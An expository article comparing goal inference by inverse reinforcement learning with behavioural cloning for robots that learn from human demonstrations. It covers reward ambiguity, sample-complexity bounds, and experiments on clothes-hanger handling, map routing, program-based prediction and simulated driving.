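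GAIL lets the robot learn from the consequences of its own mistakes, unlike plain cloning, but it needs a simulator or many real attempts. GAIL mainly produces a policy. If its classifier can only guess whether an action came from the human or the robot, it gives every action the same score, which leaves no useful reward for planning in another room. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) describes such adversarial methods as effective for imitation but generally unable to determine the reward without stronger assumptions. A related method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, can recover the reward under strict conditions, for example if rewards depend only on the situation and actions have predictable results.

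### Many rewards for the same behaviour

Even if the robot has the right intent model and unlimited demonstrations, it may be unable to tell which reward the person has. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described all the rewards that make a given policy optimal. For a finite number of situations and a reward *R* that depends only on the situation, Ruiz-Serra and Harré give the condition in matrix form. It is equivalent to

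*T*₁*V* ≥ *T*ₐ*V* for every alternative action *a*, where *V* = (*I* − γ*T*₁)⁻¹*R*

*V* is the long-run value of each situation if the person continues to act as observed. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight, and *I* is the identity matrix. *T*₁ contains the probabilities of moving from one situation to another under the person's action, and *T*ₐ contains those under the alternative. The condition requires that no other action lead, on average, to more valuable situations than the person's action does.

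A reward of zero everywhere makes the observed policy optimal, since every action is then equally good. If a reward makes the policy optimal, so does any positive multiple of it. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from worse ones, but this only breaks ties and adds no evidence about the person.

Assuming Boltzmann-rational behaviour removes some of these solutions. For example, a reward of zero would make the person choose at random, which doesn't fit someone who nearly always makes the detour. But other ambiguities remain. Suppose the designer adds a second feature to the drink scene, a bonus *b* for walking past the window on the long route. The short route then scores −1 − *w* and the long route −1.5 + *b*, so the person's choice depends only on *w* + *b*. All three rewards in the table predict exactly the same behaviour in the original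 room, again with β = 4.

| Reward | Long route chosen, laptop by short route (original room) | Long route chosen, laptop removed | Long route chosen, laptop by long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes passing the laptop (*w* = 1, *b* = 0) | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| Likes the window (*w* = 0, *b* = 1) | 88.1% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Some of each (*w* = 0.5, *b* = 0.5) | 88.1% | 50% | 11.9% |

A few trips without the laptop would be far more informative than a million more in the original room, which would not distinguish the three rewards. If the designer penalised the squares of the weights, the robot would settle on the mixture, but only because 0.5² + 0.5² is less than 1².

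Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, make the same point in general terms. The rewards under which the person's policy is optimal form a *feasible set*, and no number of demonstrations removes the ambiguity within it. Researchers have tried to narrow the set with demonstrations from several environments or several experts, and with other kinds of human feedback. The paper also replaces the yes-or-no test with a measure of how far the person's behaviour falls short of the best possible under a given reward. If the person in the drink scene always takes the long route, and the window plays no role, the shortfall is 0.5 for *w* = 0, 0.1 for *w* = 0.4, and zero for any *w* of at least 0.5. With this measure, a robot can keep rewards under which the person is slightly suboptimal, but it can't use the measure to choose between two rewards with zero shortfall.

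### Rewards that come apart when the dynamics change

Some ambiguity remains however the designer chooses the features, as long as the reward can be any function of the situation and the action. Attach an arbitrary number *c*(*s*) to each situation and define a new reward:

r̃(*s*, *a*) = r(*s*, *a*) + *c*(*s*) − γ E[*c*(*s*′)]

The last term is the discounted average of *c* over the situations *s*′ that the action may lead to. This transformation is called potential-based shaping. With γ = 1 and predictable movements, the added terms cancel to leave only *c*(start) − *c*(end). All routes between the same two points gain or lose the same amount, so the best route and the Boltzmann probabilities stay the same.

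The cancellation depends on the *dynamics*, which determine where each action leads. In the drink scene without a laptop, the short route might consist of two half-metre steps, and a shaped reward could add 3 points for the first step and subtract 3 for the second. The short route would still score −1 in total and the long route −1.5. If someone then builds a wall so that the first step of the short route leads to a corner 2 m from the table, going that way scores −2.5 under the original reward, so the robot takes the long route. Under the shaped reward, the robot still gets 3 points for the first step but never takes the step that subtracts 3. Going through the corner therefore scores +0.5, and the robot goes that way.

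In this example, the bonus remains after the change because it is tied to taking an action in a given situation, regardless of where the action leads. If the formula used the new destination instead, the bonus would disappear.

### When a cloned policy is enough

Researchers commonly apply the Boltzmann idea to tasks with many steps by assuming that the person is soft-optimal, meaning that they maximise the total reward plus a bonus for varied choices. The probability of each action is then proportional to exp(*Q*), where *Q* is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and β is absorbed into the scale of the reward.

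*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out that the cloned policy then provides a reward by itself:

r(*s*, *a*) = log π(*a* | *s*)

Under this reward, the value of every situation is the logarithm of the sum of the action probabilities, which is zero because the probabilities add up to 1. *Q* is therefore log π, and the soft-optimal policy is π itself. In the original drink scene, a person with *w* = 1 takes the long route with a probability of 88.1%, so the long route gets a reward of −0.13 and the short route gets −2.13. The difference of 2 is correct because it equals β times the person's half-point preference for the long route. However, this reward does not depend on the laptop, so it would favour the long route just as strongly after someone had moved the laptop beside that route.

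The paper proves that this simple reward is enough to compare any two policies, including ones nobody has demonstrated, provided the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. The true reward and log π differ only by shaping, which adds the same amount to the value of every policy that starts from a given situation, so the amount cancels when one value is subtracted from the other. An engineer with a cloned policy and a model of the room could therefore work out which of two serving policies the person would prefer, without recovering the true reward. The result assumes that the intent model is right, that the person takes every action at least occasionally and that the cloned policy is accurate.

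Recovering the reward exactly matters when the dynamics or the discount factor change, or when someone wants to interpret the reward, for instance to learn how bad the person thinks it is to carry a drink past a laptop. The dynamics change even in the same room if the robot's body moves differently from the person's.

The paper adds a constraint to single out one reward. For example, the designer may set the reward for doing nothing to zero in every situation, as economists often do in models of people's choices. The method first estimates the policy by classification, as in behavioural cloning, and then uses regression to find the only reward that fits both the policy and the constraint. The constraint is an assumption about the person, which the designer cannot confirm from the recordings. If the person finds it unpleasant to wait with a hot drink, a reward of zero for doing nothing is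 wrong, and the method will return a reward that differs from the person's own.

The log π construction also works for any policy that gives every action some probability, including one that a person follows out of habit. So if the designer doesn't restrict the reward, a perfect fit is no evidence that the person was pursuing a goal or that the intent model is right.

In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) considered what a robot should do in a new environment if nothing narrows down the feasible set of rewards. Picking any reward that fits is optimistic, and preparing for the worst one can be too cautious, so they proposed planning with the average. They calculated this average for three intent models: a person who is always optimal, one who is soft-optimal, and one who applies the Boltzmann rule to the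 best achievable value of each action. They chose the range of possible rewards so that no policy was favoured before the robot had seen any demonstrations.

For the always-optimal person, the average reward can be written as 1 for the action the person took in a visited situation and 0 for any other action there. For the soft-optimal person it is log π, and for the third it is log π minus the logarithm of the most likely action's probability. All three reward the robot for repeating what the person did. In simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, Lazzati and Metelli reversed the effects of the movement commands, so that "left" moved the robot right. A robot planning with these averages still tended to repeat the person's commands. The goal-inferring robot in the drink scene does better when the laptop moves because its designer gave it a short list of features, which excludes most of the rewards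 in that average.

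## How many demonstrations each approach needs

Behavioural cloning is mathematically a special case of inverse reinforcement learning. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that fitting a policy from a class P gives the same answer as fitting a reward from the class β log P, which contains one reward for every policy in P. Inferring a goal therefore doesn't by itself reduce the number of demonstrations a robot needs, but it does when the designer's list of possible rewards leaves fewer possibilities to tell apart than the set of policies a copying robot would have to choose from.

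### Cloning as goal inference

In the theorem, β is the weight of the bonus that a soft-optimal person gets for varied choices, so it is the reciprocal of the rationality parameter. If β instead stands for the rationality parameter, as it did in the drink example, the class of rewards is (1/β) log P.

The reward log π was already known to reproduce a cloned policy π. The theorem adds that the two ways of fitting agree on any set of recordings, however small. Cloning gives each candidate policy a loss, −Σ log π(*a* | *s*). The version of inverse reinforcement learning in the theorem gives each candidate reward a *shortfall*, which is the best average score anyone could achieve under that reward, including the bonus for varied choices, minus the score of the recorded trip. The robot picks the reward with the smallest average shortfall. The proof connects the two quantities for every single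 trip:

shortfall + luck = −(1/β) Σ log π(*a* | *s*)

Here π is the soft-optimal policy for the candidate reward. Luck is the value of the situations that followed the person's actions minus the average value of those that could have followed.

In the drink scene, walking has predictable results, so luck is zero. With *w* = 1 and β = 4, the best achievable score is −1.468. The long route scores −1.5, a shortfall of 0.032, which equals −log(0.881)/4. The short route scores −2, a shortfall of 0.532, which equals −log(0.119)/4.

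If the reward is (1/β) log π, every situation has a value of zero, so it makes no difference which one an action's random result leads to. The shortfall is then exactly the cloning loss divided by β, and minimising one also minimises the other.

The theorem also works in the opposite direction. Inferring a reward from a given list is equivalent to cloning restricted to the policies that rewards on the list would produce. This always holds with unlimited data, and it holds with limited data if actions have predictable results. A designer who writes down a short list of reward features is therefore indirectly choosing a small class of policies. This is useful because those policies may be hard to write down directly. "Avoid the laptop if that adds less than a metre to the path" is a short rule, but the movements it requires depend on the room, and a planner can work them out.

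### Counting the weights

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the robot's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's trips and the robot's. This is the average, over the person's trips, of the logarithm of

probability of the trip under the person's own behaviour / probability of the trip under the learned policy

The divergence is zero if the person and the learned policy behave identically. If the person takes the long route 88.1% of the time and the policy does so 80% of the time, the divergence is about 0.02.

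With *d* reward weights and *n* demonstrations, the divergence falls at a rate of *d*/*n* if the person fits the model and actions have predictable results. The demonstrations affect the fit only through their average feature totals. An average over *n* demonstrations typically has an error proportional to 1/√*n*, and the divergence grows with the square of that error, so each weight contributes about 1/*n*. Foster and colleagues had found the same rate for cloning with policies whose action probabilities are proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of *d* features.

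Suppose the reward has 5 features, such as distance, laptops passed and the tilt of the glass. The policy might need 500 features, one for each combination of 20 laptop positions and 25 places in the room. Ignoring constants, the goal-inferring robot needs 5/0.05 = 100 demonstrations to bring the divergence down to 0.05, and the copying robot needs 500/0.05 = 10,000.

The rate holds only after a minimum number of demonstrations, which is larger if some features have little effect on behaviour. It also applies only to imitation in the environment where the demonstrations took place. More trips there cannot show whether the demonstrator dislikes passing the laptop or likes the window.

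Cloning works better if the person follows a simple rule that no reward on the list would produce. Suppose the person takes the long route out of habit on 88.1% of trips, and the laptop stands beside the short route on half of the trips and beside the long route on the other half, so the person passes a laptop on half of all trips. If the designer has fixed the cost of distance at 1 per metre and β at 4, a robot with *w* = 0 predicts exactly this rate, so it settles on *w* = 0. It then predicts that the person will take the long route on only 11.9% of trips. The divergence stays at about 1.5 per trip, however many trips the robot observes. A cloned policy with a single parameter, the probability of taking the long route, would match this person's behaviour after a modest number of trips.

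### Precision and inconsistent people

A designer may care more about matching a person's score than about reproducing their behaviour. In *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025) compare how many demonstrations different methods need to come within ε of the expert's score. The score for a whole trip lies between 0 and 1. The comparison uses the logarithms of the number of candidate policies, log|Π|, and the number of candidate rewards, log|*R*|.

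For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, Foster and colleagues' result for cloning comes to about log|Π|/ε demonstrations. A short calculation explains the form. If a candidate policy departs from the expert's behaviour on more than a fraction ε of trips, the probability that it matches all *n* demonstrations is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−ε*n*). With |Π| candidates, the probability that any such policy matches all the demonstrations is at most |Π|e^(−ε*n*), which becomes small once *n* exceeds log|Π|/ε.

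If the laptop can stand in twenty places and there are two routes, a copying robot that treats each place separately chooses among 2²⁰ policies, about a million. For ε = 0.1 and a 5% risk of failure, it needs 169 demonstrations by this calculation. If the goal-inferring robot considers 16 values of *w*, it has at most 16 policies to choose from and needs 58 demonstrations. With 200 places, the copying robot would need 1,417, while the goal-inferring robot would still need 58.

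An expert who varies their behaviour is harder to learn from, because the robot has to estimate probabilities and can't rule out a policy after one mismatch. The requirements become

cloning: σ² log|Π| / ε²

goal inference with practice in the environment: σ² log|*R*| / ε²

where σ² is the variance of the expert's score from trip to trip. The second line is the bound for Li and colleagues' own algorithm. If a designer wants a shortfall of 0.01 instead of 0.1, a consistent expert must give ten times as many demonstrations and an inconsistent one a hundred times as many. This applies to both methods, so inferring the goal does not exempt a robot from the cost of human inconsistency.

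All these figures are upper bounds, or numbers of demonstrations that are certain to be enough. A method with a smaller upper bound therefore doesn't necessarily need fewer demonstrations. In the example with twenty places, the upper bound is 169 demonstrations, but a robot that memorises the right route for each place would on average cover 90% of future trips after 45.

To prove that two methods need different numbers of demonstrations, a theorist has to show that one cannot succeed with fewer than a certain number and that the other can. The general lower bounds that Li and colleagues list are 1/ε for consistent experts and σ²/ε² for inconsistent ones, and neither depends on the size of the class. They also list one pair of earlier results that does establish a difference. If the robot treats every situation separately and the expert is consistent, any method that learns from recordings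 alone needs demonstrations in proportion to the length of the task. A method that can also practise in the environment needs them only in proportion to the square root of that length. For a task of 100 steps, that is about ten times fewer demonstrations, ignoring constants and logarithms. This reduction comes from practice and does not depend on a short list of reward features.

### What the saving costs

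To find out what a reward implies for behaviour, the robot has to know where its actions lead. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume that it does. Li and colleagues let the robot find out by acting. In each round of their algorithm, the robot

1. runs its current policy and records where its actions led;
2. adjusts the reward so that the expert's trips score better than its own;
3. keeps every model of the dynamics that explains its records nearly as well as the best one;
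4. chooses, among those models, the policy that promises the highest score.

The robot has to try things out in the last step because an overly optimistic model fails only when the robot acts on it. The number of practice rounds grows with log|*M*|, where *M* is the set of possible models of the dynamics. A robot that only copies has to learn everything it needs from the expert. Here the robot learns the reward from demonstrations and the dynamics from practice, so it collects some of the data that a person would otherwise have to provide. This works well in a simulator but badly when each failed attempt makes a mess, such as a spilled drink.

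Besides making the class smaller, the knowledge can keep the robot's errors from compounding. If the person's true reward is on the list, matching the feature totals limits how much score the robot loses.

Learning a reward also takes a lot of computation, because the robot has to plan again each time it changes the reward, whereas cloning involves no planning. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe the fit as a game between a player who adjusts the reward and a player who adjusts the policy. After *K* rounds, the remaining error is proportional to 1/√*K*, so one more decimal place of accuracy takes a hundred times as many rounds. In the simplest version, the robot solves a complete planning problem in every round, while other versions only improve the policy slightly.

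Random events further increase the number of demonstrations needed. If a door on the route is sometimes locked, the feature totals partly reflect how often the person found it open, and the robot needs more demonstrations to average this out. Choosing the reward that makes the person's actions most probable should avoid this extra noise, but this fitting problem is not convex, so a search can get stuck at a solution that is only locally optimal. It is unclear whether any method can be efficient in both data and computation when events are random.

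### A simple world and a complicated expert

Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, propose a method that needs neither a model of the dynamics nor practice. They doubt that a small class of policies will usually contain a human expert's policy, because people change their habits, act irrationally and respond to things that the recordings leave out. So they assume nothing about the expert, and instead assume an environment in which the long-run value of any action, under any policy, is a weighted sum of *d* known features.

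The SPOIL algorithm (Saddle-Point Offline Imitation Learning) alternates between two steps. It first looks for the weights under which the expert's recorded actions seem most valuable compared with the robot's. It then makes the robot more likely to choose actions with a high value under those weights. Once no permitted weights make the expert's actions look better, the robot must be performing as well as the expert, because the permitted weights include those that give the true values. The number of demonstrations needed grows with *d*/ε², however complicated the expert's policy is. If the values are not weighted sums of known features, the guarantee is weaker, and the number grows with 1/ε⁴.

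Moulin and colleagues tested this in a randomly generated environment with 500 situations, 1,000 actions and only 7 features. The first expert's policy had 7 parameters. The second expert was a three-layer neural network trained to imitate the first. Averaged over ten runs, SPOIL did well with both experts, while cloning did much worse with the network expert, even though the class of networks it searched contained the expert's exact policy. Because the two experts behaved similarly, the size of that class probably explains most of the difference. An engineer who knew the 7 features could have cloned a 7-parameter policy instead.

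The environment was designed to be simpler than the expert. According to the paper, it is not unusual for the expert to be the simpler of the two, and cloning should then do better. SPOIL also did better than cloning in three standard control tasks (balancing a pole, swinging up a jointed arm and landing a spacecraft), where it did about as well as IQ-Learn, an established method that learns values from demonstrations. The experts in all these tests were trained programs, and the learners received only every 5th or 20th step of the experts' trajectories.

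SPOIL's guarantee concerns the score, so it suits a robot that has to do the task better than one that has to predict people.

### Nine trips with a clothes hanger

*Simultaneously learning intentions and preferences during physical human-robot cooperation* (van der Spaa, Kober and Gienger, 2024) reports an experiment with real people. A person and a robot arm carried a clothes hanger together between three supports, two on a rail and one on a lower peg facing another way. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to hang it. Each person also chose an order in which to move the hanger sideways, lower it and turn it, and tried to keep to that order.

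The goal-inferring robot, called the Learner, represented the person's preferences as a reward with 26 features, defined relative to the intended support. After each trip, it updated the feature weights once to better match the feature totals it had just observed. It then predicted the person's likely actions and planned its own to fit. During a trip, it kept a probability for each support and updated it by Bayes' rule after every move the person made. The designers set the penalty for a wrong action at 1 and the penalty for waiting at 0.33. With two equally likely supports, guessing incurs a penalty of 0.5 on average, so the robot waits until the person has shown the direction.

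The copying robot, the Imitator, repeated what it had last seen the person do at the same point after starting from the same support. If it had no such example, it stayed passive and let the person lead.

Each of the 24 participants, aged 19 to 77, made nine trips with each robot, and about half used the Learner first. The nine trips took between two and a half and four minutes. The Learner made no more wrong moves than the Imitator, and in most episodes it made at least as many correct ones. The Imitator did clearly better on the third trip, the only one on which people left a support for the same destination as the last time they left it. On the eighth trip, people turned back halfway and returned the hanger to its starting point, which the Imitator could not recognise as a possible goal.

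In the questionnaires, participants found the task easier with the Learner (*p* = 0.006) and felt it supported them better in going where they wanted (*p* = 0.007). They also rated it higher for understanding their preferences, for trust and for their own performance, with *p*-values between 0.03 and 0.04. They did not report significantly less effort, or that the Learner learned faster. The tests were one-tailed and covered twelve questions, and none of the results would remain significant under the strictest correction for multiple testing, which requires *p* below about 0.004.

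Force measurements did not show that the Learner made the work physically lighter. People generally exerted more force when the robot was more active, whether or not its actions were right. Van der Spaa and colleagues suspect that the robot's straight-line movements, which many participants found unnatural, were partly responsible.

The Imitator is a weak form of cloning. It stores a table of past actions, has no input for the person's likely destination and does not generalise from one starting point to another. A cloned policy that took the likely destination as an input might have closed much of the gap with the Learner. The Learner also began with a list of the possible destinations, a model of how the hanger moves and features its designers had chosen for this task.

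Inferring a reward was also not enough on its own. The researchers calculated what a plain maximum-entropy learner would have done on the trips recorded with the Learner, and it would have made more wrong moves than the Imitator in every episode except the eighth. The maximum-entropy learner had no separate model of the human partner and predicted the destination from how often the person had gone to each support before.

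A simulation of a larger task, carrying a wheel between a rack and two stands, separates these effects more clearly. When the penalty for waiting was 0.25, the Learner adapted within three trips to a person who preferred direct routes and within about six to one who preferred a detour. Even after seeing every combination of start and destination, the Imitator still had a 50% chance of a wrong move at the point where the person revealed the destination. When the penalty for waiting rose to 0.5, equal to the average penalty for guessing between two supports, the Learner also guessed and performed much like the Imitator. Part of its advantage therefore came from detecting when it was uncertain and waiting.

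Even with more trips, the Learner also had difficulty with one movement in the detour that its 26 features could not represent well.

### Planning for a whole planet

Inverse reinforcement learning can also be used with very large numbers of demonstrations. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) applies it to route recommendation with hundreds of millions of situations and hundreds of millions of demonstrated trips, and reports a 16–24% improvement in route quality worldwide.

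At this scale, the main difficulty is repeated planning. A deterministic planner, which finds a single best route, needs little compute. A stochastic policy, which assigns a probability to every action, is more robust but needs a lot of compute. The paper introduces Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, which lets engineers trade robustness against compute by adjusting the planning horizon. The researchers also compressed the road graph, divided the work by region and found better starting points for the computation.

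The reported gain is in route quality, so it is weak evidence of how many demonstrations the method needs. It shows that a reward can be worth learning even when demonstrations are abundant. A navigation service has to recommend routes between nearly any two places, and even hundreds of millions of trips will not include most of those pairs.

### Predicting people with short programs

A robot can also learn from fewer demonstrations if it makes assumptions about people's routines instead of their goals. For example, pedestrians often wait for the green light and then cross. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* that an observer can use this routine to predict what a pedestrian will do without working out where the pedestrian is going. Their method, ROTE (Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables), describes a person's behaviour as a short computer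 program.

ROTE first uses a large language model to write many Python programs that might explain the actions observed so far. It then weights each program using Bayes' rule, as inverse planning does with goals.

Each program outputs one action for each situation. To allow for errors, ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides the remaining ε equally among the others. It also favours short programs. To predict the next action, it runs the most probable programs and takes a weighted average of their predictions.

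In the drink scene, one program might be "take the long route" and another "if the laptop is beside the short route, take the long route, otherwise take the short one". Both fit any number of trips in the original room equally well, so ROTE's preference for short programs favours the first, which describes a habit. Suppose the initial odds are 4 to 1 for the shorter program, with ε = 0.1. Someone then moves the laptop beside the long route, and the person takes the short one. This multiplies the odds for the longer program by 0.9/0.1 = 9, which raises its probability from 20% to 69%. A second such trip raises it to 95%.

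A program can represent a habit as easily as a purposeful choice, so ROTE still works when the person has no goal. But like a robot that infers goals, it needs observations from more than one arrangement of the room.

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid world where agents move coloured blocks, and in a household simulator. They compared it with a cloned policy, a language model that predicted the next action directly, and AutoToM, which uses a language model to propose goals and beliefs and then applies inverse planning. ROTE was up to 50% more accurate than these methods. In the grid world, the cloned policy was trained on 900 recorded trajectories, while ROTE used the earlier steps of the trajectory it had to predict.

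This saving is smaller than it seems. ROTE's language model had already learned from a vast amount of text and code, including descriptions of how people behave, which the count of demonstrations doesn't include. The grid-world test also favoured a method that looks for programs, because its agents were ten programs the researchers had written by hand, with behaviours ranging from patrolling to searching for all the green blocks. The agents in the household simulator, however, were language models, so no short program was known to generate their behaviour.

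The researchers also recorded people playing alone in the grid world and asked other people to predict what the players would do next. ROTE predicted the players' actions about as accurately as the human observers did, and more accurately than the competing methods.

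## A driving experiment that compares the two on simulated people

In the clothes-hanger experiment, the two robots differed in more than their assumptions about goals. Swamy and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, giving a robot car the same planner with either a goal-based or a black-box model of another driver. The other driver is a computer program, so the researchers know exactly how it decides and can deliberately make the robot's goal-based model right or wrong.

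The study exists in two versions with different results. Choudhury, Swamy, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan released the first in January 2019. The revised version of May 2020 added Schulz as a fifth author and gave the robot a different manoeuvre to perform. In this version, the black-box model no longer surpasses the goal-based one with any of the drivers.

### The driver and the learners

The simulated driver controls its acceleration and turning rate, and plans five time steps ahead. Its reward is a weighted sum of five features. The reward increases when the driver moves forward, and decreases when it gets close to the robot car, gets close to a lane edge, leaves the road, or accelerates or turns harder than certain limits. The researchers tuned the weights by hand until the driving looked natural.

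The goal-based learner starts with the right five features and estimates their weights by inverse reinforcement learning. For every plan *u*ᵣ that the robot considers, it then predicts the driver's plan *u*ₕ:

predicted *u*ₕ = the plan that maximises *R*ₕ(*u*ₕ, *u*ᵣ)

*R*ₕ is the driver's total reward over the five steps. The robot chooses the *u*ᵣ that is best for itself given the predicted response, carries out the first action and plans again.

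According to this formula, the driver knows the robot's plan before choosing their own. Swamy and colleagues call this assumption very strong, because it amounts to reading the robot's mind. But it avoids an endless regress in which the robot predicts a driver who is predicting the robot. Unlike a Boltzmann-rational model, the formula also makes no allowance for human error. The unaltered simulated driver does decide this way, so the goal-based learner only has to find the weights.

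The black-box learner replaces the formula with a neural network of three layers with 128 units each. The network receives the recent movements of both cars, their current positions and speeds, and the robot's plan, and it outputs a plan for the driver. Across the two versions, the researchers trained it on three kinds of data:

- **Off-policy data** record how the driver reacts to a car that follows movements chosen in advance.
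- **On-policy data** come from rounds of the robot's own driving, and the researchers refit the network after each round.
- **Idealised exploration**, which only the revised version includes, records how the driver reacts to a robot that already plans with the true model of the driver. A real robot could not collect such data, because it would need the model it is trying to learn.

A third learner, called model-free, has no model of the driver. Unlike the other two, it also has to learn how cars respond to their controls. It uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard trial-and-error method that improves the robot's own policy in small steps.

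### Passing from behind

In the first version, the robot starts behind the driver in the same lane, and its reward for moving forward has ten times the weight of the driver's. The robot earns the most reward by staying as close as possible to the middle of the lane and driving up behind the driver, who then makes room. The researchers don't recommend driving this way on real roads. They chose the task because the robot can do it well only if it predicts how it will influence the driver.

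With the unaltered driver, the goal-based robot needed the least data and earned the highest reward. The robot with an off-policy network never learned to pass. With on-policy data it did, and it nearly matched the goal-based robot, but it changed lanes to pass and needed about 100 times more data. Swamy and colleagues suggest that the on-policy network became accurate only for encounters the robot's own driving had produced, which did not include the best manoeuvre. PPO needed several orders of magnitude more data than the black-box model and still did worse. Training it alone on the road first hardly helped.

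The researchers then altered the driver in seven ways without telling the goal-based learner, and compared it with the on-policy network.

| Altered driver | How it departs from the intent model | Which model gave the robot more reward |
|---|---|---|
| Obstructed view | Cannot see cars in its blind spots | Goal-based |
| Lane prediction | Swerves away if the robot turns slightly towards its lane | Goal-based |
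| Protective of blind spots | Dislikes having a car in its blind spots | Goal-based |
| Weaker controls | Has half the usual limits on acceleration and turning | Goal-based |
| Non-isotropic distance | Minds closeness more in some directions than in others | Black-box after about 900 samples |
| Myopic | Plans one step ahead instead of five | Black-box after about 500 samples |
| Panicking | Has weaker controls and stops at once if a car is less than two car lengths behind | Black-box, by a wide margin |

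With the myopic driver, the goal-based robot had settled on its final behaviour after about 250 samples, changing lanes and driving past. The robot with the black-box model was still hitting the other car at that point. By 2,500 samples, the black-box robot had learned that it could stay mostly in its lane and make the driver move over. The goal-based robot still changed lanes, because no set of weights could represent a driver who looks only one step ahead.

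With the myopic driver, the black-box model levelled off after about 1,000 samples, four times as many as the goal-based model. The hundredfold difference in data therefore applies to the unaltered driver and does not hold in general.

The goal-based model's four successes are also less impressive than they look in the table. Swamy and colleagues explain that a robot approaching from directly behind is almost never in the driver's blind spots. The two cars also start in the same lane, so the lane-prediction driver has no reason to behave differently. In three of the four cases, then, the goal-based model was wrong about a situation that rarely occurred.

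### Merging in front

In the revised version, the robot has to merge into the lane ahead of the driver, who must slow down to let it in. Both human models first learn from recordings of a driver alone on the road, so they make very similar predictions at the start. But the robot with the goal-based model merges in front from the beginning, while the robot with the black-box model lets the driver pass and merges behind.

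Two models can make very similar predictions of a driver's next action but different predictions of how the robot could change it. This difference matters because the planner improves its plan through small changes, and after each one it must predict how the driver's response would differ. A network trained on a lone driver predicts almost no difference, whatever the robot does. The goal-based model includes a feature for avoiding other cars, and the feature's weight was not zero after the first round of training, so the model predicts that the driver will brake if the robot moves in.

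More data did not help the off-policy network. It was trained on recordings of a robot driving past at constant speed, which affects the driver only mildly, and it did not extrapolate from mild reactions to strong ones.

On-policy data, a standard remedy for covariate shift, did not help either. The network predicted that the robot could not influence the driver, so the robot never tried to merge in front. The new recordings contained no drivers braking to let it in, so refitting the network on them did not lead the robot to try. The network may still have predicted the encounters that the robot did cause quite well.

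Idealised exploration broke this cycle because the recordings now included successful merges. According to the revised version, the black-box model then matched the goal-based model's performance with about ten times as much data. But according to the figure's caption, the black-box robot still waited, on average, for the driver to pass, which suggests a less complete recovery. Repeating the experiment without limits on how hard the cars could accelerate and turn gave similar results. PPO again needed several orders of magnitude more data and did not catch up, partly because random variations in steering rarely produce a precise merge.

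The goal-based robot also benefited from a lucky starting weight. Recordings of a lone driver contain no information about how much the driver minds being close to another car. The revised version acknowledges that with a different starting weight, and recordings in which the robot never influenced the driver, the goal-based robot would have behaved like the black-box ones. Even on-policy data might not have prevented this. A feature for avoiding cars makes it easy to represent a driver who yields, but the robot still needs some reason to give the feature a positive weight.

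In practice, a designer could make the robot try unusual manoeuvres now and then, though this would cause some bad encounters with real people. The revised version also suggests adding recordings of people interacting with each other. Human drivers often merge in front of one another, so suitable recordings would contain the strong reactions that the robot could not produce on its own.

### When a wrong prediction improves the result

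The researchers again altered the driver in the same seven ways, and added an aggressive driver who tries to stay in front of the robot. This time they gave the black-box model idealised data wherever possible. It matched the goal-based model for most of the altered drivers, but never outperformed it.

The researchers attribute this to the robot's planner, which looks only a few steps ahead and searches for improvements near its current plan, so it may reject a manoeuvre whose benefit comes later. With the aggressive driver, the goal-based model wrongly predicted that the driver would slow down. The planner therefore chose to merge, which was a bad choice over its short horizon but a good one over the whole drive.

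Suppose that being in front earns the robot 1 point per step and waiting earns nothing. Merging costs 2 points if the driver yields and 6 if the driver resists, and this driver resists. A planner that looks five steps ahead makes the following calculation:

accurate prediction: 5 − 6 = −1, so the robot waits

wrong prediction: 5 − 2 = +3, so the robot merges

If the drive lasts 20 steps, the robot that merges ends up with 20 − 6 = 14 points, and the robot with the accurate prediction gets none. If both robots planned 20 steps ahead, both would merge, and the wrong prediction would not help. If merging in front of a resisting driver took away 25 points, perhaps because of a near-collision, the robot with the wrong prediction would merge and end up with −5 points, and the other would do better by waiting.

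The goal-based model's error happened to push the robot in the direction its planner needed. According to the revised version, a wrong intent model could combine particularly badly with a short planning horizon in other environments.

Some altered drivers also made the task easier. The myopic driver, the panicking driver and the one with weaker controls all drove more slowly, so the robot could merge in front of them without trouble. The goal-based model's mistake about the panicking driver therefore did no harm here, though it had caused the model's worst failure in the first version, where the robot approached from behind and the driver stopped in its path.

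### Moving a model to another driver

In a further test, the researchers trained both models on the unaltered driver and then used them with the altered drivers without retraining. In the first version, the goal-based model earned more reward with all seven altered drivers, including the panicking driver, with whom the black-box model did far better when retrained. That version's explanation is that a flexible neural network fits its training situations closely and performs badly when they change.

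The results in the revised version were similar but less uniform. The goal-based model did better with the three slower drivers, the aggressive driver, and the driver with an obstructed view. Both models performed about as well as before with the remaining drivers who watched for lane changes or protected their blind spots.

These tests measured the robot's reward, so they don't show that the goal-based model predicted unfamiliar drivers accurately. With the slower drivers, the goal-based model's predictions still led the robot to merge, and merging worked even better than with the original driver. The black-box model received unfamiliar inputs, predicted badly and led the robot to worse plans. A robot that always merged, without predicting anything, might also have done well with the slower drivers.

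### What the researchers measured and what they expect

Swamy and colleagues say in the abstract of their March 2019 conference paper that with enough interaction data, "black box approaches eventually dominate". Their first experiment showed this for only three of the seven altered drivers, and not for the unaltered driver, with whom the black-box model only came close. They left the claim out of the revised version's abstract.

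The researchers still expect black-box models to do better on average once they have enough data from the right situations. But better predictions guarantee better driving only if the planner uses them well, which the planner in the revised experiment did not.

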